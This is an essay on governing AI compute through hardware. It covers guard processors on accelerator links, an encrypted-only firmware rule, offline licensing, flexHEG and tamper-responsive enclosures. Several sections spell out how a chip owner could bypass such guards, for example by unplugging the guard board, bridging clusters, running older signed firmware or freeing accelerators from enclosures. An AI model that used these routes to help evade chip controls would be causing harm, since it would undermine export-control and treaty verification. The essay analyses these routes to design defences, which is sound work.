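# Accelerator firmware that accepts only encrypted links, and whether external chip controls depend on it

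## Why a guard on an accelerator's links can be bypassed

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures; AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. The largest models need thousands of these chips and very few companies can make them, so some researchers have proposed governing AI through the chips. One group of proposals would place a second, much smaller chip, called a guard processor, on each accelerator's connections, where it would observe or limit what the accelerator does.

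The owner of an accelerator can defeat a guard on its links by connecting the accelerator in a way that bypasses the guard. A possible remedy is an encrypted-only rule, under which the accelerator runs only if its links are encrypted and authenticated to an approved device. The accelerator's own firmware would normally enforce that rule, so it is unclear whether an external guard controls anything by itself.

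### The links of an accelerator

Training a leading model takes many accelerators. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Chips that share a training job constantly exchange intermediate results. Each chip also depends on a host, an ordinary computer that loads programs and data into it and starts its calculations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the connections in a modern data centre, which fall into five kinds.

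| Link | What it joins | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe (about 128 GB/s on an H100) | The accelerator to the host and the network card | Programs, commands, data, and traffic bound for the wider network |
| NVLink (about 900 GB/s on an H100) | NVIDIA GPUs to one another, often through switches | Intermediate results of a shared calculation |
| Backend network (up to 100 GB/s for a recent network card) | Servers and racks to one another | The same kind of results, over longer distances |
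| Frontend network | The cluster to storage and the internet | Saved copies of models, outside traffic |
| Management network | Operators to a small controller on the board | Physical monitoring and maintenance |

An H100 also exchanges about 3,000 GB per second with its own memory. That traffic stays next to the chip, so a guard on the external links cannot reach it.

### What the guard is for, and against whom

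Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, place the guard between the accelerator and everything outside it, where it can inspect incoming data and block or encrypt outgoing data. They suggest that it could enforce a limit on the computation used for one model, a licence that expires, and a limit on how many accelerators can work together. Because the guard would check these rules locally, a developer could show compliance without handing its model to an inspector.

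Guards can accurately count the computation behind a model only if intermediate results travel over the guarded links. Each guard would record how many operations went into an intermediate result and send that tally with the result to the next guard. Adding up the tallies gives the total for the finished model. A result that bypasses the guarded links arrives without a tally, so the total is too low.

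The accelerator's owner is the one with a reason to bypass the guard. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the party being checked the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. The Prover may be a company or, under a treaty, a government. It keeps the accelerators in its own buildings, and its staff have administrator rights, so they choose the operating system, install the updates and lay the cables. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, treats this physical possession as the main difference between governing hardware and governing software.

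Ordinary data-centre security protects a customer's data from thieves, from other customers on the same machines and, in newer systems, from the company that runs the machines. The customer wants this protection on and will reject a machine that lacks it, whereas an owner who wants to bypass a guard would rather have it off. Ansari cites a RAND study of the H100, which found that the chip's security features, designed for shared cloud use, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

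How hard the owner will try to bypass the guard depends on the setting. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who no longer care about being caught. A company under domestic law is a covert adversary. It could trust only a few employees with the secret, although Volkswagen's emissions fraud involved dozens of staff. Random inspections would also limit how many chips it dared to alter. A state that openly abandons a treaty could assign thousands of specialists to the task. A guard that only reports past use has to withstand covert cheating, while one that must prevent future use has to withstand overt cheating as well.

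An owner evading a limit on computation may have to modify thousands or millions of devices, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights, its trained parameters, may need to compromise only one, as Petrie and Aarne point out. A bypass might therefore be tolerable if it takes weeks of laboratory work per chip, but not if it takes only a screwdriver and a cable.

### A direct connection around the guard

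The simplest bypass needs no laboratory. Ansari mentions a proposal to keep communication between chips below 1 GB per second outside an authorised group. The proposal began with a request for comment from the US export-control agency. Suppose a guard enforces this limit from a small board between the accelerator's PCIe connector and the rest of the server. A model the size of the largest Llama 3 takes up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, so copying it off the accelerator through the guard would take at least thirteen and a half minutes, far too long for ordinary training across the boundary.

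The owner now switches the server off, removes the guard's board and plugs the accelerator straight into the host. An ordinary accelerator cannot detect that a guard was ever there. The host recognizes the accelerator and loads the usual software, and the same 810 GB can leave over PCIe in a little over six seconds. The owner has not broken the guard's encryption, altered its code or opened its casing. The guard's log is still accurate, because no traffic has passed through it.

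An owner can also bypass a guard without removing it. A guard built into the network card covers the backend network, but the 72 GPUs in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, which doesn't pass through that card. Petrie and Aarne's list of likely attacks includes bridge devices, extra hardware that secretly joins clusters the Verifier believes are separate. An owner could also obtain accelerators before anyone fits guards to them, a weakness Petrie and colleagues acknowledged in 2024.

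Building the guard into the accelerator would make it much harder to detach. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take one to four years of design work on the leading chips, and that the new generation would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old one in leading-edge development. A separate guard could be added to existing accelerators sooner, and outsiders could audit it more easily than a block inside a proprietary chip. However, Petrie and Aarne concede that an attacker may find a separate guard easier to detach.

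### If the accelerator refuses the direct connection

The encrypted-only rule would keep the guard separate and make it useless to remove. The rule relies on four tools from cryptography. Encryption scrambles a message so that only a holder of the right key can read it, but by itself it does not reliably show who sent the message or whether anyone changed it on the way. Authentication lets the receiver check both. The sender attaches a short code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match.

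A digital signature does a similar job with two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. A session key is a temporary secret that two devices set up when they connect and discard afterwards. They use it for most of their traffic because signatures and other two-key methods are too slow for that.

If the accelerator in the example holds the guard's public key, it can require the guard's signature before it accepts commands. When it starts, the accelerator sends a random number over the link. The guard signs the number, the accelerator checks the signature, and the two set up a session key. From then on, the accelerator ignores any command without a valid authentication code and encrypts everything it sends. If the owner removes the guard and plugs the accelerator into the host, the host cannot sign the random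 number, so the accelerator stays idle.

Checking identity only at the start would not be enough, because the owner could let the guard open the session and then move the cable to another device. With a session key, the new device cannot produce valid codes or read what the accelerator sends. The rule must also cover every link over which the accelerator can do useful work, including NVLink. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a Prover has to get around only the weakest part of a verification system.

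Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes roughly 75 operations. At 900 GB per second, that is about 7 × 10¹³ operations per second, or some 3% of an H100's capacity for simple 8-bit arithmetic. For PCIe, the share is about 0.5%. These are order-of-magnitude figures, but they give little reason to think that computation alone rules out encrypting the links. Dedicated circuits could also take over the work.

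Protecting the check itself is a harder problem. It would normally be in the accelerator's firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages a chip. Firmware can usually be replaced by an update, so an owner who can install their own version could leave the check out.

The usual defence is secure boot, in which the chip verifies the digital signature of each piece of firmware before running it. The checks begin with unchangeable code and keys, known as the root of trust. The chip will not run the owner's home-made version because it lacks the manufacturer's signature.

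A device may accept an old firmware version that the manufacturer signed years before the encrypted-only rule existed, because the signature is still valid. Rollback protection refuses firmware with a version number below a minimum stored in the device. To block versions without the rule, the manufacturer has to raise that minimum above them.

Attestation lets a remote party check which firmware a device is running. The device signs a report of its firmware and settings, and a Verifier can check the signature and compare the contents with an approved list. Attestation does not stop the owner from running other firmware, but it may reveal the change or leave the owner without a valid report to show.

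### The flexHEG proposal

Doubts about these defences predate the guard proposals discussed here. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed special firmware that would have accelerators log their own training runs. Shavit warned that a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access could undermine both attestation and firmware signature enforcement, so the proposal also included physical inspection of a random sample of chips.

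Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), an idea from the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, aimed for a stricter standard. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without permanently disabling the device, even by sophisticated physical tampering. The design had four layers: a secure processor to judge compliance; the inputs it needs, including an interlock that the accelerator's instructions must pass through; tamper detection that can disable the chip; and a power source that keeps the protection running when the device is unplugged.

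Petrie and colleagues' interim report followed the same month and came close to stating the encrypted-only rule. They preferred a separate guard chip but recognized that someone could obtain unrestricted accelerators through tampering or diversion in the supply chain. A footnote makes an exception for an accelerator that is "cryptographically paired" with a particular guard and cannot operate without it. The report lists how to pair two separate components securely as an open research question.

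The British research funder ARIA commissioned a three-part series on flexHEG, which appeared in April 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), retreats from the original vision of chips that enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by themselves. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues had come to think this infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and nobody could justify so much trust in a device without long experience of its use. They accepted that occasional physical inspections would probably be necessary and made enforcement optional, so that a guard might only supply evidence. The second part is Petrie and Aarne's technical report, and the third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers uses between states.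 Ansari's survey a year later still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development.

People who work on these designs hold three views about what enforcement should depend on. The first is that it depends on the accelerator's firmware, because a guard cannot control a chip that will work without it. The second is that it depends mainly on the guard and on a secure enclosure around both chips, which shows evidence of tampering or disables the device when someone opens the enclosure, so that the owner cannot secretly reach the bare connector. The third relies on proof and inspection, and does not need the accelerator to reject anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping the cables between a data centre and the outside world and recording a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of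 the data that passes, to compare later with what the owner declares. This design leaves the accelerators' firmware unchanged, but it assumes physical monitoring of the whole site to make sure that no other cable leads out.

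## The case that the accelerator's firmware decides

If an accelerator works just as well without its guard, the owner loses nothing by removing the guard. Several published designs imply that the accelerator's firmware has to prevent this, although nobody appears to have published the argument in full. Petrie and colleagues came close in 2024 with their footnote about an accelerator that cannot operate without a particular guard. Assembled from such designs, the argument has five steps:

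1. A guard controls only the traffic that passes through it.
2. The owner chooses the wiring.
3. So only the accelerator can make other wiring useless.
4. The accelerator's firmware sets its behaviour.
5. So whoever controls that firmware controls the guard's effect.

### Testing the five steps

A recent experiment shows that a guard can block unapproved jobs when all traffic passes through it. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, built a guard in front of an accelerator on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure. To start a matrix multiplication, software has to write 12 values into the accelerator's control registers, including the addresses of the data and a start bit. The guard holds back all 12 until it has checked that a separate authority approved the complete list and that nobody has used the approval before. With a language model running,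 the guard let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or sent a second time. The accelerator itself needed no changes.

These results depend on the gate being the only path from the processor to the registers. The cable taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose need the same condition to hold across a whole data centre. A guard can learn something about traffic that bypasses it, for instance by measuring the accelerator's power use, but measuring power does not let it block a command. Petrie and colleagues also consider a guard that throttles the power supply, which would give it control without access to the data. However, an owner can replace a power connection as well as a data cable. The first premise still holds if it covers power as well as traffic.

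El-Hadedy's experiment also shows that the second premise fails when the attacker controls the software but cannot touch the hardware. The path to the registers runs inside the chip, and software cannot reroute it as long as trusted parties control the gate's key, reset, clock and configuration. El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope, but the owner of a data centre can open the server.

An inspector could take the choice of wiring away from the owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and three include licences that the chip's firmware enforces. The paper itself favours a regime in which inspectors initially have continuous physical access, with cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If someone trustworthy watches every cable, the accelerator does not have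 to refuse unencrypted links. The second premise therefore describes sites that the owner runs with few or no inspections.

Step 3 leaves out two other ways to make a bypass useless. One is for guards to refuse to exchange data with any accelerator that has no guard. This would keep an unguarded accelerator out of a monitored cluster, but an owner who removed a thousand guards could still connect those accelerators to one another.

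A designer could also withhold something the accelerator needs. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure whose physical properties generate a secret key, so that opening it destroys the key. If the accelerator's firmware is encrypted with that key, opening the enclosure also stops the accelerator from starting. But an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could use it on every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues suggest that early flexHEG servers might disable themselves after an intrusion by wiping the memory that holds their start-up code. Both designs work by depriving the machine of its firmware, which fits the argument that the accelerator's firmware decides.

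The fourth premise is a simplified description of current chips. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU contains between 10 and 40 small processor cores. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the host's driver and can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controller. Firmware running there could presumably open a link or leave it shut. But an accelerator board holds several components with their own firmware, sometimes from different manufacturers, so the argument applies to all firmware that can open a link or move data across one. It also assumes that the chip's designer has left the decision to open a link to firmware, and a future chip could be designed differently.

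The conclusion is narrower than its wording suggests. Someone who can replace the firmware can make the guard irrelevant, but cannot make it sign a false approval. The guard must also be secure, because sound firmware would achieve little if the guard were compromised. The manufacturer usually controls the firmware by signing it, although several parties could share the signature.

### The rule as a sequence

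An accelerator that followed the encrypted-only rule would go through these stages each time it started:

1. **Power on.** Secure boot checks the firmware's signature, and rollback protection refuses versions that predate the rule.
2. **Keep the links closed to work.** They carry handshake messages, but no command that could start a calculation or read the memory.
3. **Begin the handshake.** The accelerator sends a new random number, and the device at the other end signs it.
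4. **Check the peer.** The accelerator verifies that the signature belongs to an approved guard. If it does not, the links stay closed.
5. **Load the keys.** The two devices agree on a session key, and the accelerator loads it into the circuits that encrypt and authenticate the link.
6. **Open the data path.** The accelerator accepts commands with valid authentication codes and encrypts everything it sends.
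7. **Close again on any failure.** After an invalid code, a lost connection or a reset, the accelerator stops work, erases the session key and returns to stage 2.

The middle of this sequence resembles Petrie and Aarne's protocol for connecting guards to one another. An operator first declares which devices may send data to which. Each guard looks up the public keys of its permitted partners in a local table, or asks an outside authority for the keys and for permission. It then generates a random session key, encrypts it for each partner and sends it. The partners decrypt the key and load it into the circuits on their incoming links. Under the encrypted-only rule, the accelerator would have to perform one side of such an exchange itself.

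In El-Hadedy's system, a reset clears the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so the design relies on a trusted party to control resets. The owner of an accelerator can switch it off at any time. The rule must still hold when the accelerator restarts, so the links must start closed whatever state they were in before.

The check in stage 4 ties the accelerator to the guard. If the accelerator skipped this check and required only encryption, the owner could connect it to an ordinary computer, which would agree on a session key and encrypt all its traffic. Nobody could read or alter the data on the cable, but none of it would pass through the guard. Authentication codes would not help, because they would prove only that each message came from the computer that opened the session.

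The H100's confidential-computing mode, for example, uses dedicated circuits to encrypt PCIe traffic between the chip and a protected environment on the host's processor. This helps a customer who distrusts the company running the machine. But a company that owns both the accelerator and the host can encrypt the link between them without a guard. An encrypted link satisfies the rule only if the accelerator has authenticated the other end as a guard.

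The owner must also be unable to edit the list of approved guards, or they could add their own computer. The manufacturer might place the list inside the signed firmware, or store one public key there and let an authority use the matching private key to certify guards. If the accelerator accepts any certified guard, replacing a broken one is easy, but a thief who extracts one guard's private key could impersonate it to many accelerators. Pairing each accelerator with a single guard would confine the damage to one machine, but repairs would then need a secure way to pair the accelerator with a new guard.

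### What the rule has to cover

One unprotected port would be enough for a bypass. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting model weights, says that accelerators must encrypt all data on the links between chips, including NVLink, its competitor UALink and custom designs. It also says that the host's access to the accelerator's memory must be withdrawn before the accelerator decrypts incoming data, and restored only after it finishes encrypting outgoing data. Otherwise, the host could bypass the link's encryption by reading the decrypted data from memory.

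The management network matters too. Petrie and Aarne describe a replaceable server-management module that plugs into PCIe and might be able to read the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA also lets other companies' devices read that memory directly, although its confidential-computing mode blocked this when Petrie and Aarne wrote. Some network switches add up results as they pass them on, which requires decrypting the traffic, so each of these switches would also have to be an approved device.

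The rule can have no exception that the owner can switch on. Engineers use debugging and diagnostic modes to find faults, but an owner could use a mode that opened a plaintext link to evade the guard. The manufacturer could require its own signature each time someone activates such a mode.

Finally, the accelerator must do no useful work before the handshake, even on data already in its memory. If it kept calculating after losing contact, an owner could load a job through the guard, disconnect the guard and let the job finish unobserved. Some maintenance functions, such as temperature readings and signed firmware updates, would still have to work while the links are closed, because technicians could not otherwise repair an accelerator whose guard had failed.

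### Offline licensing as a precedent

The closest worked-out design for this kind of refusal is offline licensing, in which a chip stops computing unless it holds a current licence from a regulator. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, suggested a staged approach in which firmware updates would bring early versions to exported chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) then described the simplest version such an update might deliver.

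Each licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its memory and checks four things:

- the licence names this chip;
- its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before;
- the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative;
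- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does not compute. Otherwise it records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and checks for another licence. In Petrie's example, the allowance is 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for almost six days at two billion cycles per second.

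Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection, and permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Petrie rates attestation, duplicate meters and evidence of tampering as moderately important. The permanent memory stores the chip's identity and the record of used licences. A chip without suitable memory for that record could instead generate a request containing random data each time it started, for the regulator to sign. This variant closely resembles the handshake with a guard.

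| | Offline licensing | Encrypted-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| State after power-on | No computation | No work over any link |
| What permits work | A licence signed by the regulator | A handshake signed by an approved guard |
| Protection against reuse of an old approval | Record of used licences, or a new random number | A new random number for each handshake |
| What stops work | The allowance runs out | An invalid code, lost connection or reset |
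| What the chip checks about its connections | Nothing | The identity of the device at the other end |

Petrie inferred from NVIDIA's public documentation that the H100 already had the highly important features, but did not establish how much secure memory was free. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six months, with deployment possible within a year. The change would probably be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining restrictions NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between types of work.

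These figures do not apply directly to the encrypted-only rule. A licensing update adds a meter and a signature check, whereas the rule also needs a guard at the other end and encryption on every link at full speed. A firmware update cannot add encryption circuits to a link that lacks them. Petrie and Aarne mention that the accelerator's ordinary computing units might do the encryption instead, but designers would still have to find a safe way to deliver the keys. The estimate is better evidence about the logic that refuses unencrypted links, which is small and would probably take months to write for a chip with the right hardware.

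Petrie's design is still vulnerable to physical attacks. An attacker might interfere with the wires that feed the meter, disable the mechanism that halts the chip, or disturb the chip during secure boot so that it runs altered firmware. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key would not need to touch the chip's circuits. Petrie expected physical attacks to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, which would be enough to hinder smuggling. There are limited grounds for expecting existing protections to do more than that because, according to CNAS, their designers did not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also proposes periodic authorisation through firmware, accepts that such measures would not provide perfect security.

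Offline licensing calls the need for an external guard into question. If firmware can reliably refuse to work without a licence, it could perhaps enforce the other limits too, and nobody would need a second chip. One reason to keep the guard is that its rules may be long and change often, while the accelerator has to perform only one short check. Outsiders can also audit a separate guard more easily. Ansari also considers existing on-chip performance counters the weakest of three ways to meter computation against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and firmware interfaces can reach them.

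Petrie and Aarne value a guard on the data path partly because it requires little trust in what happens inside the accelerator. The guard loses this advantage under the encrypted-only rule, because a government relying on it would also have to trust the accelerator to refuse unencrypted links. This requires less trust than a complete monitoring system inside the accelerator would, but it still requires an audit of every way into the chip.

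### Fixing the refusal in the chip

Replaceable firmware is a poor place for a permanent rule, because a later version can leave the rule out. A defender of the encrypted-only rule can reply that a designer could instead put it in read-only code that runs first, in one-time fuses that permanently require authenticated links, or in link circuits that have no route for plaintext.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, applied this approach to licensing after concluding that sophisticated physical attacks could target single points of failure in a firmware-based design. The newer design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the accelerator. Each block generates a random number and requests a signed licence that contains it. A valid licence raises the block's allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls with each authorised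 operation. While the allowance is zero, the block does not perform a small task the chip needs, such as part of an addition.

The public key for checking licences is part of the block's circuitry, so the chip holds no secret to steal and no firmware update can replace the key. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Ansari sees a weakness in this arrangement because the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

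Petrie's blocks would not enforce the encrypted-only rule as they stand. A licence permits a certain amount of use, whatever the accelerator is connected to, so an owner could obtain licences through the guard and then connect the accelerator to something else. To prevent this, blocks on the links would have to check each message's authentication code. Placing blocks on the data path seems feasible, since Petrie suggests that some could contain the switches that route data inside the chip. The designer would also have to keep session keys away from the firmware. Otherwise, altered firmware could give a key to the owner's computer, which could then pose as the guard.

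Petrie warns that an attacker might write programs that use only the parts of the chip without security blocks, and recommends an audit to confirm that several blocks control every path for computation and data.

If a designer solved these problems, step 4 would no longer hold, because the designer would have decided before manufacture whether the accelerator accepts a link, leaving the firmware no say. Step 3 would still hold, because the accelerator would still have to refuse the link. The strongest general conclusion is that a detachable guard depends on the accelerator and, on a chip with a replaceable check, on the firmware.

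A refusal built into fixed circuits is hard for anyone to change, including engineers who need to repair it. A flaw in the handshake would last as long as the chip. If a thief obtained the private key that matches a built-in public key, the manufacturer could not replace the public key. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, requiring several parties to approve a licence, and mixing blocks that rely on different cryptographic methods in case someone breaks one of the methods. Petrie and Aarne see a similar problem with any fallback set of rules that nobody can revoke, because nobody could patch its security flaws without the users' cooperation.

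Fuses would allow a little more flexibility than a key in the circuit layout, which is the same on every chip of that design. A manufacturer could use fuses to write a particular guard's key into each accelerator after production, and could reserve spare ones for replacement keys. But an attacker could try to exploit any way of changing the approved guard, and the number of fuses limits how many times the key can be replaced.

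Fixed circuits would also arrive late. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for design and replacement add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. If one had started in April 2025, when they published the estimates, the change would have been complete between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. They had wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Their estimates are rough, and they assume that the stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. With slower growth, older chips would stay useful for longer.

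Petrie's licensing proposal deals with the delay by starting with firmware and moving to hardware later, with the same licence format for both. The encrypted-only rule could be introduced the same way if the handshake stayed the same, so that guards made for the first version would work with later chips. Accelerators already in data centres could enforce the rule only after a firmware update, and only on links that their existing hardware can encrypt.

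## The case that the guard and its enclosure decide

The case for relying on firmware assumes that the owner can reach the accelerator's connectors. A designer could prevent that by sealing the accelerator and its guard in one enclosure, with all outside connections going through the guard. The owner could then rewire everything outside the enclosure without bypassing the guard.

Petrie and Aarne set out this design in their 2025 technical report. Its main advantage is that nobody has to trust the accelerator's firmware. If the owner of a sealed accelerator installs altered firmware that opens every link and ignores every rule, the accelerator's output still has to pass through the guard, which can block it. The same applies to a bug or backdoor in the manufacturer's original firmware. The guard can therefore treat the accelerator as a black box, dealing only with its inputs and outputs.

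### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne call a guard on the main data path an interlock. All instructions and data for the accelerator pass through it, and it encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. The short link between the accelerator and the interlock can carry plaintext because the enclosure keeps the owner away from it. The interlock must also be able to read this traffic. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that accelerators may encrypt the data they exchange, which would prevent a device that only taps the link from reading it.

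The interlock could be a block on the accelerator's die, a small chip beside it, part of its memory, or a separate component that relays traffic. The closer it is to the processor, the more data it has to handle without causing delays. It must also change with each new generation of accelerator, whereas a device that only takes measurements could stay the same for longer.

The black-box argument is weaker for rules about computation than for rules about traffic, such as who may receive a model. To count an accelerator's operations, the interlock could read the accelerator's performance counters, inspect the programs sent to it or estimate the number from its power use. But altered firmware could falsify the counters or run something other than the program it received. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guard could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Ideally,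 the guard would be about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, enough to recheck roughly half a percent of the work. This would expose false results but would not by itself reveal undeclared extra work.

An outside developer could build an interlock with less help from the accelerator's designer, whereas a firmware change normally needs the manufacturer's signature. That would be useful if a treaty had to cover several makes of accelerator at short notice. Ansari agrees that a single enclosed guard is easier to protect than circuits scattered across a chip, but calls it a single point of failure. Ansari also notes that the published literature has not addressed how much performance would be lost by sending all of a chip's traffic through the guard.

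### The network card as interlock

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers to turn into an interlock. It already carries traffic between servers, and recent cards have programmable processors and encryption circuits. Data-centre operators can also replace it. Amazon, for example, is fitting its own cards to its NVL72 systems, and its Nitro system already uses such cards to isolate customers from one another. Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million project to combine a network-card interlock with a tamper-evident enclosure. If integration proved straightforward, deployment could follow within two to four years.

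A guard on the backend network card does not cover NVLink, the frontend network or the management network. All 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack can therefore share a calculation without sending anything through the card, and the host can load the job from a local drive and save the results there. The guard could miss a job that runs within one rack, although it would detect one that spans several.

How much an owner could do inside one rack depends on the job. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 GPUs in 56 days. The same training would take more than four years on 72 chips of the same speed, even if the work divided perfectly among them. But Blackwell chips are faster, and running or adapting a finished model takes far less computation than training one.

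A designer could close the NVLink gap by enclosing the whole rack, so that NVLink never leaves the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems might work somewhat like this, with one custom network card guarding an entire server or a small group of servers. The drives would have to be inside the enclosure too, and every cable leaving it would need a guard.

### How guards form a cluster

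Sealed accelerators can share a job only if their guards can exchange data securely. The guards do this through Petrie and Aarne's protocol for encrypted cluster formation, which the handshake under the encrypted-only rule resembles. The operator declares the network, and each guard then obtains its recipients' public keys and uses them to send its session key. Permission is one-way, so a guard allowed to send data to another is not necessarily allowed to receive data from it. If an outside authority supplies the public keys, it can also limit bandwidth or time and issue a certificate of approval. Recipients can check this approval before loading the sender's session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

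A guard uses the same session key for all its recipients because AI jobs often send the same data to many machines. Even so, if 16,000 guards all communicated directly, they would need about 256 million encrypted copies of their 16,000 session keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a central approval service could reduce this work.

Sharing keys also weakens security, because every recipient holds the sender's session key. An attacker who compromises one guard can therefore read what the sender transmits and forge messages in its name. The sender could partly remedy this by occasionally using its private key to sign a digest of what it has sent, which would let recipients detect forgeries.

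### Refusal by the other guards

The accelerator does not take part in this key exchange. If it has no guard, the other guards will not send it a session key, and they will reject its messages because it cannot produce valid authentication codes. The rest of the cluster can therefore refuse an unguarded accelerator even if its firmware would accept any connection.

In a server with eight H100s, each sealed in an enclosure with its own guard, every guard creates a session key and sends a copy to each of the other seven. If the owner opens one enclosure without damaging the accelerator and connects that accelerator directly to the network, it receives encrypted data that it cannot read. The other seven guards discard whatever it sends, so the owner has gained one accelerator that can work only by itself.

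The owner might do better by keeping the removed guard running. It still has its private key, so the other seven guards accept it, whatever the owner has connected behind it. The owner could put the freed accelerator there, or a hundred unguarded accelerators that would count as one in the cluster. The protocol authenticates the guards, but only the enclosure ensures that a particular accelerator is behind each one. To prevent this, the enclosure has to destroy the guard's private key when opened.

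Suppose the owner opens all eight enclosures, and the guards lose their keys but the accelerators survive. None of the accelerators can join a governed cluster, but they can still exchange data over plaintext NVLink, because that requires no guard and their firmware accepts unencrypted links. Together they have 640 GB of memory, enough to run the largest Llama 3 model at one byte per parameter.

Eight accelerators are too few to train a leading model. If they were as fast as H800s, they would need about 39 years to train DeepSeek's V3, whereas a thousand could do it in under four months if the work divided perfectly among them. Refusal by other guards is therefore a good defence against an owner who can free only a few accelerators, but a poor one against an owner who can free thousands.

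A small group of chips would also be hard to find. An eight-GPU server draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect only facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s.

The guards can still limit what the freed accelerators are useful for. If the guards never let a model leave the governed cluster in readable form, the owner has to use models from elsewhere on the freed accelerators. The guards also have to check incoming data, because the owner could train part of a model on the freed accelerators and bring it into the cluster disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an audited explanation for outside data, or delaying it. A delay of a few seconds might hinder two groups of accelerators from training one model at the same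 time, while a delay of months would slow an owner who moved a model between groups in stages.

### Whether an opened enclosure yields a working chip

The two views differ on what condition the accelerator is in after its owner opens the enclosure. If it no longer works, the guard and enclosure have prevented a bypass, regardless of what the firmware would have allowed. If it still works and accepts any link, the enclosure has only made the bypass slower or easier to notice.

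A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has broken in, perhaps through seals and cameras, but leaves the accelerator working. It deters an owner who fears discovery, provided that somebody inspects it and acts on the evidence. A tamper-responsive enclosure responds automatically when its sensors detect a breach. The sensors might include a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off.

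The argument depends on what that response does. In the 2025 flexHEG overview by Petrie and colleagues, it erases the secret keys on both chips and can optionally disable the accelerator permanently. Erasing the keys prevents the guard from attesting to anything and keeps the accelerator out of governed clusters, but it does not necessarily stop eight accelerators from working together. To stop that, the response has to damage the accelerator or erase something it cannot run without.

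In *flexHEG*, a talk on the proposal, Dalrymple (2025) makes it a requirement that a device someone has cut open "should fail bricked", meaning it should be useless afterwards. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to do this electrically. Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through critical parts of the chip, which suits existing accelerators because it requires no change to the main die's design. Alternatively, a designer could scatter thousands or millions of one-time electrical connections through a new chip, and the chip would stop working once the tamper response changed them.

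Dalrymple thinks reliable protection is physically possible, because any route into a device has to cross its surface and a designer should be able to list all the routes. The design divides the problem into six parts, and Dalrymple says some of these are not yet completely solved.

### Doubts about the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. When they wrote, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest physical-security rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken these, although attackers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne found it difficult to estimate how much it would cost an attacker to defeat each additional device, which largely determines whether a state could free eight accelerators or thousands.

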